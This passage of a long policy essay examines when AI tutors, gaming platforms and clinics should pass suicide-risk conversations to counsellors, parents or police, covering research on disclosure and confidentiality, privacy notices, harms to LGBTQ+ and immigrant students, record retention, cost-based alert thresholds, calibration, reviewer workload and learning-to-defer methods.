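| Confidentiality with exceptions | 62% |
| Complete confidentiality | 72% |

Across the two groups that heard a promise, 46.5% were willing to discuss sexuality, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard none.

An operator that sends alerts cannot honestly promise complete confidentiality, so it must choose between the first two rows. The honest promise did nine points better than silence, but with fewer than 200 students in each group, chance could explain a gap of that size (the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 19 points). The students were also describing what they would do with an imaginary doctor.

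*The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015) compared how 789 members of the US National Guard answered two questionnaires about current suicidal thoughts. The soldiers knew that their answers to one could lead to a referral to mental health staff on site, and that their answers to the other would not. On the private questionnaire, 9.4% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 6.0% on the other, or 36% fewer. The questionnaires were different measures and always came in the same order, so confidentiality may not explain the whole gap. Soldiers may also fear for their careers in a way that students do not.

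*Observational research with adolescents* (Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of 12- to 17-year-olds that found a larger effect. In that study, 1% of adolescents reported suicidal thoughts when researchers said they would share information with parents, compared with 8% when researchers promised confidentiality. Unless the adolescents were randomly assigned to hear one message or the other, some of that gap could come from differences between the groups. Even so, it suggests that naming parents as the recipients strongly affects what adolescents disclose.

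### Why people hide suicidal thoughts

*Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. Of these, 191 had never told the professional about the thoughts. The most common reason, which 133 chose, was concern that the professional would not keep the information confidential, but 61 said nobody had asked.

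Fear of reporting is not always the main reason people hide suicidal thoughts. Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, studied 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had at some time thought about suicide. The share who had hidden these thoughts from a clinician ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. The most common reasons were what the researchers call negative internal experiences, presumably feelings such as shame. A better privacy policy will not help users who are too ashamed to disclose their thoughts. The results may differ from the Australian survey's partly because that survey offered a list of reasons that included confidentiality, while Peterkin's team sorted the reasons people gave.

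Some people who deny suicidal thoughts to a clinician are telling the truth at the time. NEJM Journal Watch describes interviews with 26 people who attempted suicide within about two months of denying suicidal thoughts at an appointment. Some had feared that the clinician would overreact, but for others the thoughts began later, under the influence of alcohol or drugs.

People who fear the consequences of disclosure often overestimate them. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), 70% of 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts feared practical consequences, above all being forced into hospital, which they expected even for mild thoughts. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or controlled. A student quoted in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* was holding back from her university counsellor because she had moved to another state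 and did not know its reporting laws. An operator can address these fears by saying plainly what does and does not lead to a call.

Past handovers may also affect what people are willing to disclose. *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (2022) surveyed more than 1,000 teenagers, from the US and elsewhere, with a history of treatment and self-injurious thoughts or behaviour. Their most common reason for holding back was fear that the provider would tell a parent. Those whose therapist had told a parent without involving them thought they were less likely to disclose again, and they had worse symptoms and worse relationships with their parents. The survey cannot show whether the therapist's action caused this, because therapists may be more likely to tell a parent without involving the teenager when the family is already in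 trouble.

### Students and chatbot users who know they are watched

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group critical of school monitoring, asked students about monitoring in 2022. About half agreed with a statement that they kept their real thoughts to themselves because somebody might be monitoring them online, and about 80% were more careful about what they searched for, according to Education Week (2022). The statement includes a reason for the behavior, which makes it easy to agree with, and it does not mention suicide. Students who had only stopped searching for games in class would also count as more careful. CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022) reports higher discomfort among students with a learning difference or physical disability, at more than six in ten.

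Students have some reason to expect punishment. In the same Center for Democracy & Technology research, 78% of teachers at monitored schools said the software had flagged students for discipline, and 54% said it had connected students with a counsellor or similar adult. A school that wants students to confide in its AI tutor should bar staff from using suicide and self-harm alerts for discipline, and tell students that it has done so.

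In CDT's survey for the 2021–22 school year, 63% of both students and parents thought the benefits of monitoring outweighed its risks, though Education Week (2023) reports that support later fell.

Evidence about chatbots is more indirect. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who left a platform that asked for a face scan to verify age, fearing they would be hacked or identified. Other users supported limits for minors but found sudden, total restrictions harmful because they had come to rely on the chatbot to cope. These accounts concern age checks and restrictions, not reports to a third person, but they show that a safety measure can drive away a user it was meant to protect.

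A student who stops confiding in the tutor may confide in a different AI, which may have no way to reach her counsellor. In a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 38% of students agreed that talking to AI was easier than talking to their parents.

### Writing in order to be noticed

Some users want someone to find out. In interviews for *The dynamic developmental process of adolescent non-suicidal self-injury disclosure*, teenagers who had hurt themselves described dropping hints. One neither hid nor mentioned the injuries and "just waited for someone to notice". An alert would be the response this teenager hoped for.

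The National Guard study gives weak evidence of the same thing. Its percentages imply that about 46 soldiers reported suicidal thoughts only on the private questionnaire, while about 18 reported them only on the one that could lead to a referral. Some of the 18 may have answered inconsistently, but others may have wanted the referral.

NEJM Journal Watch reports a study of 5,137 adolescents and their parents in the Philadelphia area in which half the parents were unaware of their child's suicidal thoughts. People may also type what they would not say aloud. *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It*, in Psychiatric News, describes a study in which nearly 60% of those who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them by phone less than 24 hours later.

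Explaining confidentiality rules can build trust. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of minors, concludes that even brief conversations about these rules appear to make adolescents more willing to disclose sensitive matters. It also cites research in which most adolescents had never had such a conversation with their mental health provider.

The evidence shows that some people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear what will follow. It does not show how many students would stay silent because of a tutor's notice about its alerts, or whether they would outnumber the students who would write because they wanted help. The evidence also does not justify omitting the notice, because students would still learn about the alerts when a classmate's mother got a call, and might then assume that the tutor reports everything.

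A district could measure the effect by randomly assigning each student one of two honest notices and counting the warranted cases that reviewers confirm in each group. At the tutor's base rate of one in 1,000, it would need about 100,000 conversations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 36% fall in confirmed cases. That is two weeks of the district's traffic, but the trial may need to run longer because conversations with the same student tend to be similar.

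### Who is harmed most

A phone call home that would get one student help could leave another without a place to live. In CDT's 2022 survey, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said that they or someone they knew had been outed, meaning that others had learned of their sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent. Education Week reports a figure of 13% among all students at monitored schools for outings caused by the monitoring software. Neither figure measures the share of students who were outed, because hundreds of students at a school could answer yes about the same case.

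The harm can be severe even if it is rare. *Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents* asked adolescent males who have sex with men about joining trials of HIV-prevention drugs. Those who worried more about confidentiality were less willing to join (correlation −0.45). One participant wrote that at the first word about LGBTQ youth, "I'd most likely be disowned".

A school that learns a student's gender identity or sexuality may be unable to keep it secret. Hurkadli and Stewart (2026), in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag*, write that more US states are requiring schools to reveal this information to parents. The safest course is to keep it out of the alert. The detector should look for danger and ignore sexuality as a topic. GoGuardian's filter, by contrast, regularly flagged counselling sites and pages about LGBTQ issues, according to an EFF post co-written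 by Prince.

Contact with the authorities is also riskier for some students than for others. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) found that 44% of teachers at monitored schools knew of students the police had contacted because of the monitoring. Education Week reports that special education teachers, and teachers in schools that get federal money for low-income students, were more likely to know of such a case. Hurkadli and Stewart mention several recorded instances of immigration officers contacting students after monitoring software flagged them. In CDT's *Hand in Hand*, a 2025 survey of 806 teachers, 17% said their school or district had shared information such as grades and attendance with immigration enforcement, and 9% said a staff member had reported a student on their own initiative. These figures do not concern AI conversations, but frightened families are unlikely to see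 AI conversations as different.

Students who have only a school laptop cannot easily take a private question elsewhere, so poorer students bear more of the monitoring.

It is better to give every student the protections that gay or undocumented students need than to have the AI work out who those students are and treat them more cautiously, which would create a record that could hurt them. These protections are alerts that leave out sexuality and immigration status, a check for danger at home, and a mental-health team instead of police where one can arrive in time. None of this should delay an ambulance for a student who has taken an overdose.

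### Notice, consent and choice

A notice at the start that a person may see the conversation lets users decide what to disclose, but many will forget it or never read it. A notice at the moment of risk gets read, but it may be unfair because the user has already disclosed the risk. University of Washington's *Case Review Case of Jordan* (2026), a teaching case, describes a student who admits to having suicidal thoughts but no plan. The clinician explains the limits of confidentiality only after this admission, and Jordan begs, "Please don't tell my parents."

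The tutor should show a short privacy notice at the start of each session and repeat its main point when a student turns from schoolwork to her feelings. If her first personal message already suggests suicide, the tutor should ask about that first and give the reminder immediately afterwards, because a reminder before the question could discourage her from disclosing suicidal thoughts.

Consent in advance works best where there is a continuing relationship. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, an analysis of TikTok posts, suggests that clinician and patient agree before any crisis on when hospital would be necessary. At his next appointment, the clinic and its patient might agree that his clinician will call him after two nights without sleep, and that the clinic will phone his sister only if he doesn't answer. For minors, the University of Minnesota's *Confidentiality, Privacy, and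 Privilege with Adolescent Clients* describes a framework in which counsellors discuss several possible disclosure rules with the young person and the family at the outset.

A student who has to use the tutor for homework has not consented by clicking "OK". The school should call its notice an explanation, and seek real agreement on the parts she can refuse.

The student can often have a say in how the handover happens, even when she cannot prevent it. The tutor can ask which of two counsellors she would prefer, offer to help her write the first message, or let her speak to her mother before the counsellor does. The survey of teenagers whose therapists had told a parent gives some support for involving her. She may also know which adult will stay calm. If the danger is not immediate, the tutor might give her until the end of the school day to make contact herself. The counsellor then checks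 that she has.

### What to pass on, keep and correct

Each recipient should get what they need to act. A counsellor needs to see the worrying passage, but a parent who only has to go upstairs and sit with their child needs just a reason and an instruction. Suppose a student became suicidal after quarrelling with a girlfriend her parents don't know about. The message to her mother should say that she has talked of ending her life, but should not mention the girlfriend.

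The recipient of a short message cannot tell whether the operator has misread the conversation. Trusted Contact sends a reason but no transcript, and warns the contact that its systems may be wrong. Any brief notice should include the same warning.

Retention limits matter because a record can leak long after the danger it describes has passed. In March 2026 a hacker claimed to have broken into P3 Global Intel, a tip line that more than 30,000 US schools use for reports of self-harm, abuse and threats. The material allegedly contained more than 8 million submissions, some dating from 1987, according to Briefly's *Millions of Anonymous Student and Crime Tips Exposed in Major Data Breach*. In *A Potential Breach of an Anonymous Tip App* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026), a school-safety consultant warned that students will not trust anonymous reporting if it is not really anonymous. Records can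 also be released through public records requests. *Silent Surveillance*, a campaign leaflet, notes that the Associated Press received 3,500 unredacted documents containing sensitive student data in response to one.

Hurkadli and Stewart point out that the main US laws on children's data do not comprehensively require organisations to collect and keep as little as possible, so an operator has to set its own limits. It could delete the text of a dismissed flag after 30 days and keep only a count. It could keep the file on a real handover until the end of the following school year and give access only to a few named staff. If the law or a court requires it to keep something longer, it should keep only that item.

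If the operator deletes flagged material too soon, errors become impossible to correct. EFF notes that when Gaggle removed the photography students' pictures in Lawrence, school administrators could not see what it had flagged either. The operator should therefore keep the evidence until the deadline for contesting an alert has passed.

Under a workable procedure, the operator tells the user what it sent and to whom, unless that would put someone in danger. The user can then ask someone who did not make the original decision to review it. If the alert was wrong, the operator corrects the record and tells everyone who received it. OpenAI gives Trusted Contact users an email address for feedback, which is less than this procedure provides. A challenge cannot delay an urgent handover, but it can keep a mistaken one from still affecting a student the next school year. Complaints can also change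 the policy. The Lawrence district removed the software from student journalists' devices after the students objected.

### When a warning raises the danger

An AI should normally tell the user before handing over a conversation, even if the user is upset. Distress is a reason to explain carefully and let the user help choose what happens, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is dangerous.

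Telling a user about a handover can be dangerous. If the man in the gaming community learns that the platform is about to call the police, he may set off for his victim's home at once. A message about a handover can also alert an abuser who is reading over a child's shoulder. In these cases, the reviewer should delay the notice until the person at risk is safe.

The hardest case is a student who has pills in her hand and writes to an AI tutor that she will swallow them if anyone comes. If the tutor tells her that help is coming, she may carry out the threat. If it says nothing, someone she did not expect will walk into her room, and she may never confide in anyone at school again. The reviewer should send help and delay telling her, since she can recover from a loss of trust but may not survive an overdose. The tutor should keep her talking and try to persuade her to put the pills out of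 reach. Once an adult is at the door, it should tell her what is happening.

If the student asks whether the tutor has told anyone, it should say that it cannot promise secrecy when her life is in danger, even though she may guess that it has. A lie might gain five minutes, and might even be better for this one student. But the operator is setting a rule for every student, and once students hear that the tutor lies about alerts, they will have little reason to believe any of its assurances.

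Only a reviewer should be able to delay a warning, and only for a specific reason found in the conversation, such as a threat to act if anyone comes. The reviewer should record that reason. A general feeling that the user will take the news badly is not enough.

### Two notices for the tutor

A poor notice might read:

> We may monitor conversations for quality and safety, and we may share information with appropriate parties when necessary or required by law.

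A student cannot tell from this whether a sad message will lead to a phone call home. If she fears her parents, she will probably assume it will.

The district in the Friday-night example has an overnight reviewer and staff on call. It could write:

> This tutor is a computer program, and your chats with it are not completely private. Software checks them for signs that someone could be seriously hurt, and if it finds any, a trained person reads the chat. If that person thinks you or someone else is in serious danger, they will contact a school counsellor or another member of staff, who may call your parent or carer. They will call 911 if someone could be hurt before another adult can help. We will usually tell you first and ask who you would like us to contact, but we may wait if telling you could put someone in danger. If you are not safe at home, you can tell the tutor, and we will contact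 someone outside your home. If an adult is hurting you, we have to report it. Feeling sad, swearing or asking about sex or sexuality does not by itself lead to a call, and we do not punish students for talking about suicide or self-harm. Afterwards you can ask to see what we sent and tell us if we got it wrong. You can also call or text 988 at any time. It is separate from the school, but it may send help if your life is in danger.

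The first paragraph of the notice can appear at the start of every session. The rest can be one click away and read aloud in class at the start of term. The school must also keep to the notice, so it cannot promise that a question about sexuality will stay out of alerts until it has checked its state's law and the detector's settings. Before using the notice, the school should ask a few students to explain in their own words who would get a call, and rewrite any sentence they misunderstand.

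## Calculating the threshold

A district that wants its AI tutor to alert counsellors has to decide how likely danger must be before the tutor sends an alert. A parent who has lost a child may want that threshold close to zero, while a counsellor who has spent a month opening useless alerts will want it much higher. The threshold follows from a judgement about how much worse it is to miss a student in danger than to send a needless alert.

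### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a conversation is a warranted case, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the system notifies the counsellor, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. Notifying is therefore better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

notify when p > F ÷ (F + M)

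The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a needless notice, so nobody has to put a value on either one separately. If a miss is fifty times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. Computer security teams face the same problem with alerts about possible attacks, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same formula with a ratio of ten to one, which gives 9.1%.

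M is the harm that the notice would have prevented, which may be much less than all the harm that follows. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug with a 1% risk of a side effect as serious as the heart attack it is meant to prevent. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, only patients with a risk above 10% should take it. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. Similarly, an email that nobody opens until Monday prevents little harm on Friday night, so its M is small and its threshold should be high, though having someone on duty would be a better remedy.

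Few people can say offhand how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. It is easier to ask a counsellor how many students she would check on needlessly to reach one who needed her. If she says 50, the threshold is about 2%. She should answer for the weakest alert worth sending, because the average alert will be well above the threshold.

### A threshold for each action

The costs differ from one action to the next, so the thresholds do too. The ratios below are illustrative.

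| Action | How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a helpline number | 999 | 0.1% |
| Notifying the counsellor | 50 | 2% |
| Phoning a parent without the student's consent | 15 | 6% |
| Sending the police | 4 | 20% |

The police ratio is low because a needless visit does so much harm, not because a death matters less. Comparing rows is a useful way to check the ratios. If a miss is equally bad in each row, the ratios imply that a needless police visit is 12.5 times as harmful as a needless notice to a counsellor. Someone who thinks it is 100 times as harmful should set the police threshold at 67%.

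Each action also needs its own probability. A student may have a 30% chance of needing a counsellor and a 1% chance of needing the police. M for a police visit covers only the harm that a gentler step would not have prevented, so it is close to zero if the student's mother can reach her within two minutes.

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, modelled American primary care patients to calculate how accurate predictions must be to justify each of two treatments. They counted a treatment as worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 per year of healthy life gained. Follow-up phone calls, which cost $96 per patient and cut suicide attempts by 17%, were worthwhile if at least 0.8% of the flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. Cognitive behavioural therapy cost $1,088 per patient and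 needed at least 1.7%. The therapy costs eleven times as much as the calls, but its threshold is only about twice as high because it prevents about three times as many attempts and every flagged patient needs the same $76 assessment first.

So even the algorithms that Spittal's team judged too inaccurate for screening could justify a friendly phone call, but not an unwanted call to a student's parents. Ross's model counts only money and patients' time, and an unwanted call does more harm than that to a frightened teenager.

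### Calibration

The rule requires p to be a real probability, so the detector must be calibrated. About 2% of the conversations it scores at 2% should be warranted cases, and about 20% of those it scores at 20%. A detector can rank conversations well without being calibrated. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a cancer model's predictions by ten. The patients would stay in the same order, but a man whose risk is 40% would be told it is 4% and would turn down a biopsy he needs.

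Detectors for rare dangers often err in the other direction, because developers train them on data with far more crises than real traffic contains. Suppose half the training examples were crises and the detector scores a conversation at 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1. Only 1 in 1,000 of the tutor's conversations is a crisis, which is odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying the two gives corrected odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%, which is below the threshold for notifying a counsellor.

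Letting a language model decide when to involve a person is an unreliable substitute for the score. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and whether a Wikipedia comment was toxic. The paper estimated how accurate each model's answers had to be before the model acted rather than escalated. This level ranged from 53% to over 100%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it. Models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

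Telling a model how bad a mistake is compared with escalating did not reliably improve its decisions. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating raised its share of right choices only from 62% to 64%. With extended reasoning as well, it reached 79%. Newer models may do better, and the models tested were judging their own answers rather than a user's safety. But comparing a score with a threshold takes one line of ordinary code, so an operator has no reason to leave that step to a model.

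An operator can check calibration by having clinicians label conversations from each range of scores. Of 1,000 conversations scored at 2%, about 20 should warrant a handoff, though chance alone could produce anything from 11 to 29.

### Strict, lenient and reviewed settings

The district's detector flags 95 of the 100 warranted cases in a week, along with 1,998 other conversations. Suppose a stricter setting has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.8%. The district could also keep the lenient setting and hire a reviewer who forwards 90% of the warranted flags and dismisses 95% of the others. The table compares these options, as well as the strict setting with a reviewer.

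| Setting | Conversations a reviewer reads | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts staff act on | Cases helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0 | 95 | 1,998 | 50% | about 47 |
| Strict | 0 | 80 | about 200 | 90% | 72 |
| Lenient, with reviewer | 2,093 | about 85 | about 100 | 90% | about 77 |
| Strict, with reviewer | 280 | 72 | about 10 | 90% | about 65 |

The response rates are illustrative, since studies disagree about how much attention falls as useless alerts increase. With these rates, the strict setting helps 25 more students than the lenient one, although it detects 15 fewer. The lenient setting would help more students if staff acted on more than 76% of its alerts.

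Even if staff acted on every alert, the lenient setting would be hard to justify. It finds 15 more cases than the strict setting but raises about 1,800 more false alarms, or 120 for each extra case, so it is better only if a miss is more than 120 times as bad as a false alarm. This is easy to overlook because about 4.5% of all its flags are warranted, which is well above the 2% threshold, but only 0.8% of the flags it adds are. An operator considering loosening a detector should ask the vendor what share of the extra flags are warranted.

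### Staff hours and delay

The lenient setting with a reviewer helps the most students, but someone has to read 2,093 conversations a week. At five minutes each, that takes 174 hours, more than the 168 in a week, so one reviewer on duty day and night would keep falling further behind. With two always on duty, the average wait would be about two minutes if flags arrived at a steady average rate, but the district would need eight or nine full-time staff. Waits would be longer in the afternoon and evening, when students do most of their writing. The strict setting's 280 conversations would take about 23 hours a week to read.

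A reviewer could save time by reading faster. *Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives* (Keierleber, 2022) reports that Gaggle pressed its reviewers to check 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. At that speed, the 2,093 conversations would take seven hours. But a former reviewer said the pace left too little time for long chat logs, and a hurried reviewer misses more. If the reviewer's sensitivity fell below about 84%, the lenient setting with a reviewer would help fewer students than the strict setting without one.

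A few long conversations can hold up all the others. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard formula in which the average wait is proportional to 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of the reading times divided by their mean. If c rises from 1 to 2, the wait becomes two and a half times as long. The paper's model also implies that overloaded reviewers will sensibly check only the riskier items and spend less time on each. A team that falls behind therefore raises its own threshold, and the operator may not find out.

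It also makes sense to skip the reviewer in the clearest cases. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for doctors, who should do nothing below the lower one, treat at once above the upper one, and order a test in between. For the tutor, the reviewer's reading serves as the test. Suppose a false alarm is ten times as bad as having to read a conversation, and a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm. With the reviewer described above, the lower threshold is about 0.3% and the upper one about 14%. Above 14%, the system should alert the counsellor directly, because the reviewer would wrongly dismiss one warranted case in ten. For a police visit, where a miss is only four times as bad as a false alarm, the upper threshold is about 70%. Few detectors are reliable enough to justify skipping the reviewer at that level, which is one more reason for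 a reviewer to check every case that could lead to a police visit.

### The threshold that capacity sets

Suppose the counsellors can follow up 150 alerts a week. If the system ranked the week's conversations by risk and sent the top 150, the score of the 150th would be the capacity threshold. Conversations arrive one at a time, so the operator would have to estimate this score from earlier weeks. The operator should then use the higher of the capacity threshold and the cost threshold, and exempt emergencies from the limit.

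If the capacity threshold is the higher of the two, the district believes that conversations scoring between the thresholds deserve a counsellor, but they will not get one. The tutor can still offer those students a crisis line or an appointment. The district should report the number of these conversations to the school board every month, since it is the best argument for hiring another counsellor.

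A suicide prevention programme for American military veterans shows how much a narrow limit can miss. The programme flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk, about 6,800 people a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* found that 98.1% of the patients who died by suicide were not flagged. The flagged 0.1% accounted for 1.9% of the deaths, which is far better than chance, but no model could find most of the deaths in so small a group.

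Matching alerts to capacity is not always best, because people also ask for help without an alert. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, imagine 100 people, of whom 10% would ask for a service unprompted and 60% would ask if flagged. Flagging the 40 at highest risk produces 30 requests. If the service has 40 places, ten stay empty, so it should flag 60 people instead. If it has only ten places and allocates them at random, it should flag 30, because the extra requests crowd out people who need the service more.

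In this example, flagging 40 people instead of the best number loses about a fifth of the possible benefit when there are 40 places, but only about 1% when there are ten. A counsellor who sees students in order of risk rather than at random avoids much of the crowding out. In a simulation based on hospital data about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Chan and colleagues found that commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the possible benefit.

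Institutions can also expand capacity at extra cost. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) compares a hospital that has only three intensive-care beds with one that can convert surgical beds for its sickest patients. The second hospital recovers some of the benefit lost to limited capacity, but a false alarm costs it more. A district could likewise pay an on-call counsellor for each extra case and set a higher threshold for using her.

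### Objections to the ratio

Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a needless alert, whether or not anyone has thought about it. This is true even though many people will feel that a student's death and an embarrassing phone call do not belong on one scale. A system that sends alerts only above 50% gives the same weight to a missed suicidal student as to a needless email. Berk, Sorenson and Barnes (2016), in *Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence*, criticise conventional risk tools for treating all errors as equal.

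The objection is stronger as a complaint about false precision, since nobody can show that the right ratio is 50 rather than 40. It also holds when an action is required or wrong regardless of the ratio. A teacher must report suspected abuse even if the report will cause distress, and an alert should not reveal a student's sexuality to her parents just because that might be useful. Such rules should constrain the calculation rather than be weighed in it.

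The ratio can also make a moral choice look technical. Berk's team write that many stakeholders think it far worse to release a violent offender than to detain a harmless one, but the harmless person detained might disagree. In Durham, England, researchers consulted the police about which errors a tool for forecasting reoffending should avoid. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* reports that the tool was 98% accurate at avoiding the error they feared most, classing a dangerous offender as low risk, but only about 63% accurate overall. The police helped choose that balance, but suspects were the ones harmed when the tool overestimated their risk.

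Publishing the ratio is the best answer to this worry. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that AI offers a chance to state values that professionals would otherwise leave unspoken. A counsellor who decides by instinct is also weighing the two errors, but parents cannot see how. The operator should publish its reasons with the ratio, so that nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

The most practical objection is that operators leave out harm to other people. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides when a person should check an AI's moderation decisions. It sets the cost of a review at the reviewer's time multiplied by the hourly wage, and the cost of a mistake at the business lost when customers leave. On this basis, a mistake cost only about one and a half times as much as a review. If the gaming platform used the same method, the member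 whose address a stranger now has would count only as a possible lost customer.

For the school, F should include the student's embarrassment, the risk of punishment at home and the loss of trust. If a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, and each false alarm carries a 1% chance that another student in danger will hear about it and keep quiet, this loss of trust increases F by half and raises the threshold from 2% to about 3%.

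### Testing a range of ratios

People who cannot agree on one ratio may still agree on a range, and decision-curve analysis shows whether their disagreement matters. It calculates the net benefit of each policy at each ratio in the range. For the school, in warranted cases per week:

net benefit = true alerts − false alerts × (F ÷ M)

The last term converts false alarms into the number of misses that would be equally bad. Vickers and colleagues also describe subtracting the burden of the test itself. Here the test is the reviewer's reading, which again counts as a tenth of a false alarm per conversation. The table assumes that staff act on every alert.

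| How many times worse a miss is | Threshold | Lenient | Strict | Lenient, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | 85 | 79 | 84 |
| 100 | 1% | 75 | 78 | 82 |
| 50 | 2% | 55 | 76 | 79 |
| 20 | 5% | −5 | 70 | 70 |
| 10 | 9% | −105 | 60 | 55 |

Sending no alerts has a net benefit of zero, so at a ratio of 20 the lenient setting is worse than having no detector. Alerting on every conversation is far below zero at all these ratios. If one board member says 30 and another says 150, they don't need to agree on a ratio, because the lenient setting with a reviewer is best throughout that range. If their answers range from 10 to 50, the best choice depends on the ratio, so they need to keep discussing it. The lenient setting without a reviewer is best only in the top row, and it wouldn't be best there either if staff acted on only half of its alerts.

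The board should agree on the range of thresholds before it sees the results. Vickers and colleagues warn that researchers often find where a model performs well and then recommend that threshold. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* set its range first, at 5 to 30% for sending a sample to an expert. A 5% threshold treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and a 30% threshold treats it as 2.3 times as bad.

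### Who should set the ratio

The vendor should supply the detector's error rates at several settings, but it should not choose the ratio, because misses and false alarms affect it little. In a school district, the elected board should choose it after hearing from counsellors, parents and students, including some who have been through a crisis and some whom the software has wrongly flagged. For the gaming community, the platform's safety staff should decide after consulting moderators, who know how much work an alert makes, and members, who may be harmed if the detector misses a threat against them.

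The clinic can let each patient influence the threshold. Doctors already accept more needless biopsies for a patient who is very worried about cancer than for one who dreads the procedure. A patient who was hospitalized after sleepless nights may want his clinician to call at the first sign of another, while one who hates such calls may accept more risk, up to a limit the clinic sets.

Whoever sets the ratio should not adjust it for staff shortages. If the district raises its threshold because it has too few counsellors, it should say so rather than claim that misses have become less serious. Its published statement could read: "We would rather check on 50 students who turn out to be fine than miss one who needs a counsellor. This year our counsellors can follow up only 150 alerts a week, so some students we would like to check on will be offered a helpline or an appointment instead."

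## Learning the policy from past cases

Once the district has decided how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, it still needs good estimates of risk and of what counsellors will do with an alert. After a year it will have thousands of flagged conversations on file, many with notes on what happened next, and it could train a system on them to decide when to hand over a conversation. Most existing methods for this assume that an expert is waiting to answer. The files also give a distorted picture of which students needed help.

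### Learning to defer

In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed classifiers that may decline to answer, at a fixed price for each refusal. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed price with the errors of whoever decides next, and called the result learning to defer. Training minimises this total over all past cases:

cost = (1 − s) × model's error + s × (person's error + cost of asking)

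Here s is 1 if the system passes the case to a person and 0 if it decides alone. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model whose predictions are uncertain for melanomas without pigment. With a fixed penalty for passing on a case, the model would pass all of these melanomas to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide alone.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, made this easier to train by treating "ask the person" as one more answer the model can give. If asking carries no penalty and all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to ask whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. They train the model and the deferral rule together, because a model that cannot be accurate on every case should be accurate on the cases the person gets wrong. For example, if the district's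 reviewers recognise plain statements of suicidal intent but not gaming slang, training should focus on making the detector accurate on the slang.

Later work covers several experts with limited time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each expert receives in each batch, such as one day's cases, because a workload that is manageable over a month can still be too much on a single day.

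Reviewers' accuracy also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a system trained to follow the changing accuracy of three people who labelled images. The system beat a standard method by 0.87 to 2.96 percentage points even without being told whether their answers were right. Feedback added little unless someone's accuracy departed from its usual pattern. A district may therefore learn a good deal about its reviewers' accuracy from just the time of day and the length of the shift.

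### When the person is not there

Mozannar and Sontag assume that the system can query the expert at any time. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most research in the field covers one model and one human, and it learns the rule for assigning cases from stored decisions. A stored decision shows what the counsellor concluded but not the 61-hour delay before she concluded it.

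Suppose a conversation has a 1% chance of being a warranted case. As before, a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, reading a conversation is a tenth as bad as a false alarm, and the reviewer forwards 90% of warranted cases and 5% of the others.

| What the system does on Friday evening | Expected cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|
| Leaves the conversation alone | 0.50 |
| Sends it to a reviewer on duty | 0.20 |
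| Sends it to a reviewer who reads it on Monday, when only a tenth of the harm is still preventable | 0.60 |

A system trained on these costs would stop handing over such conversations on Friday evenings, and the student would get no help. The district should therefore give the system more options, such as a crisis line and an on-call counsellor, each with its measured response time.

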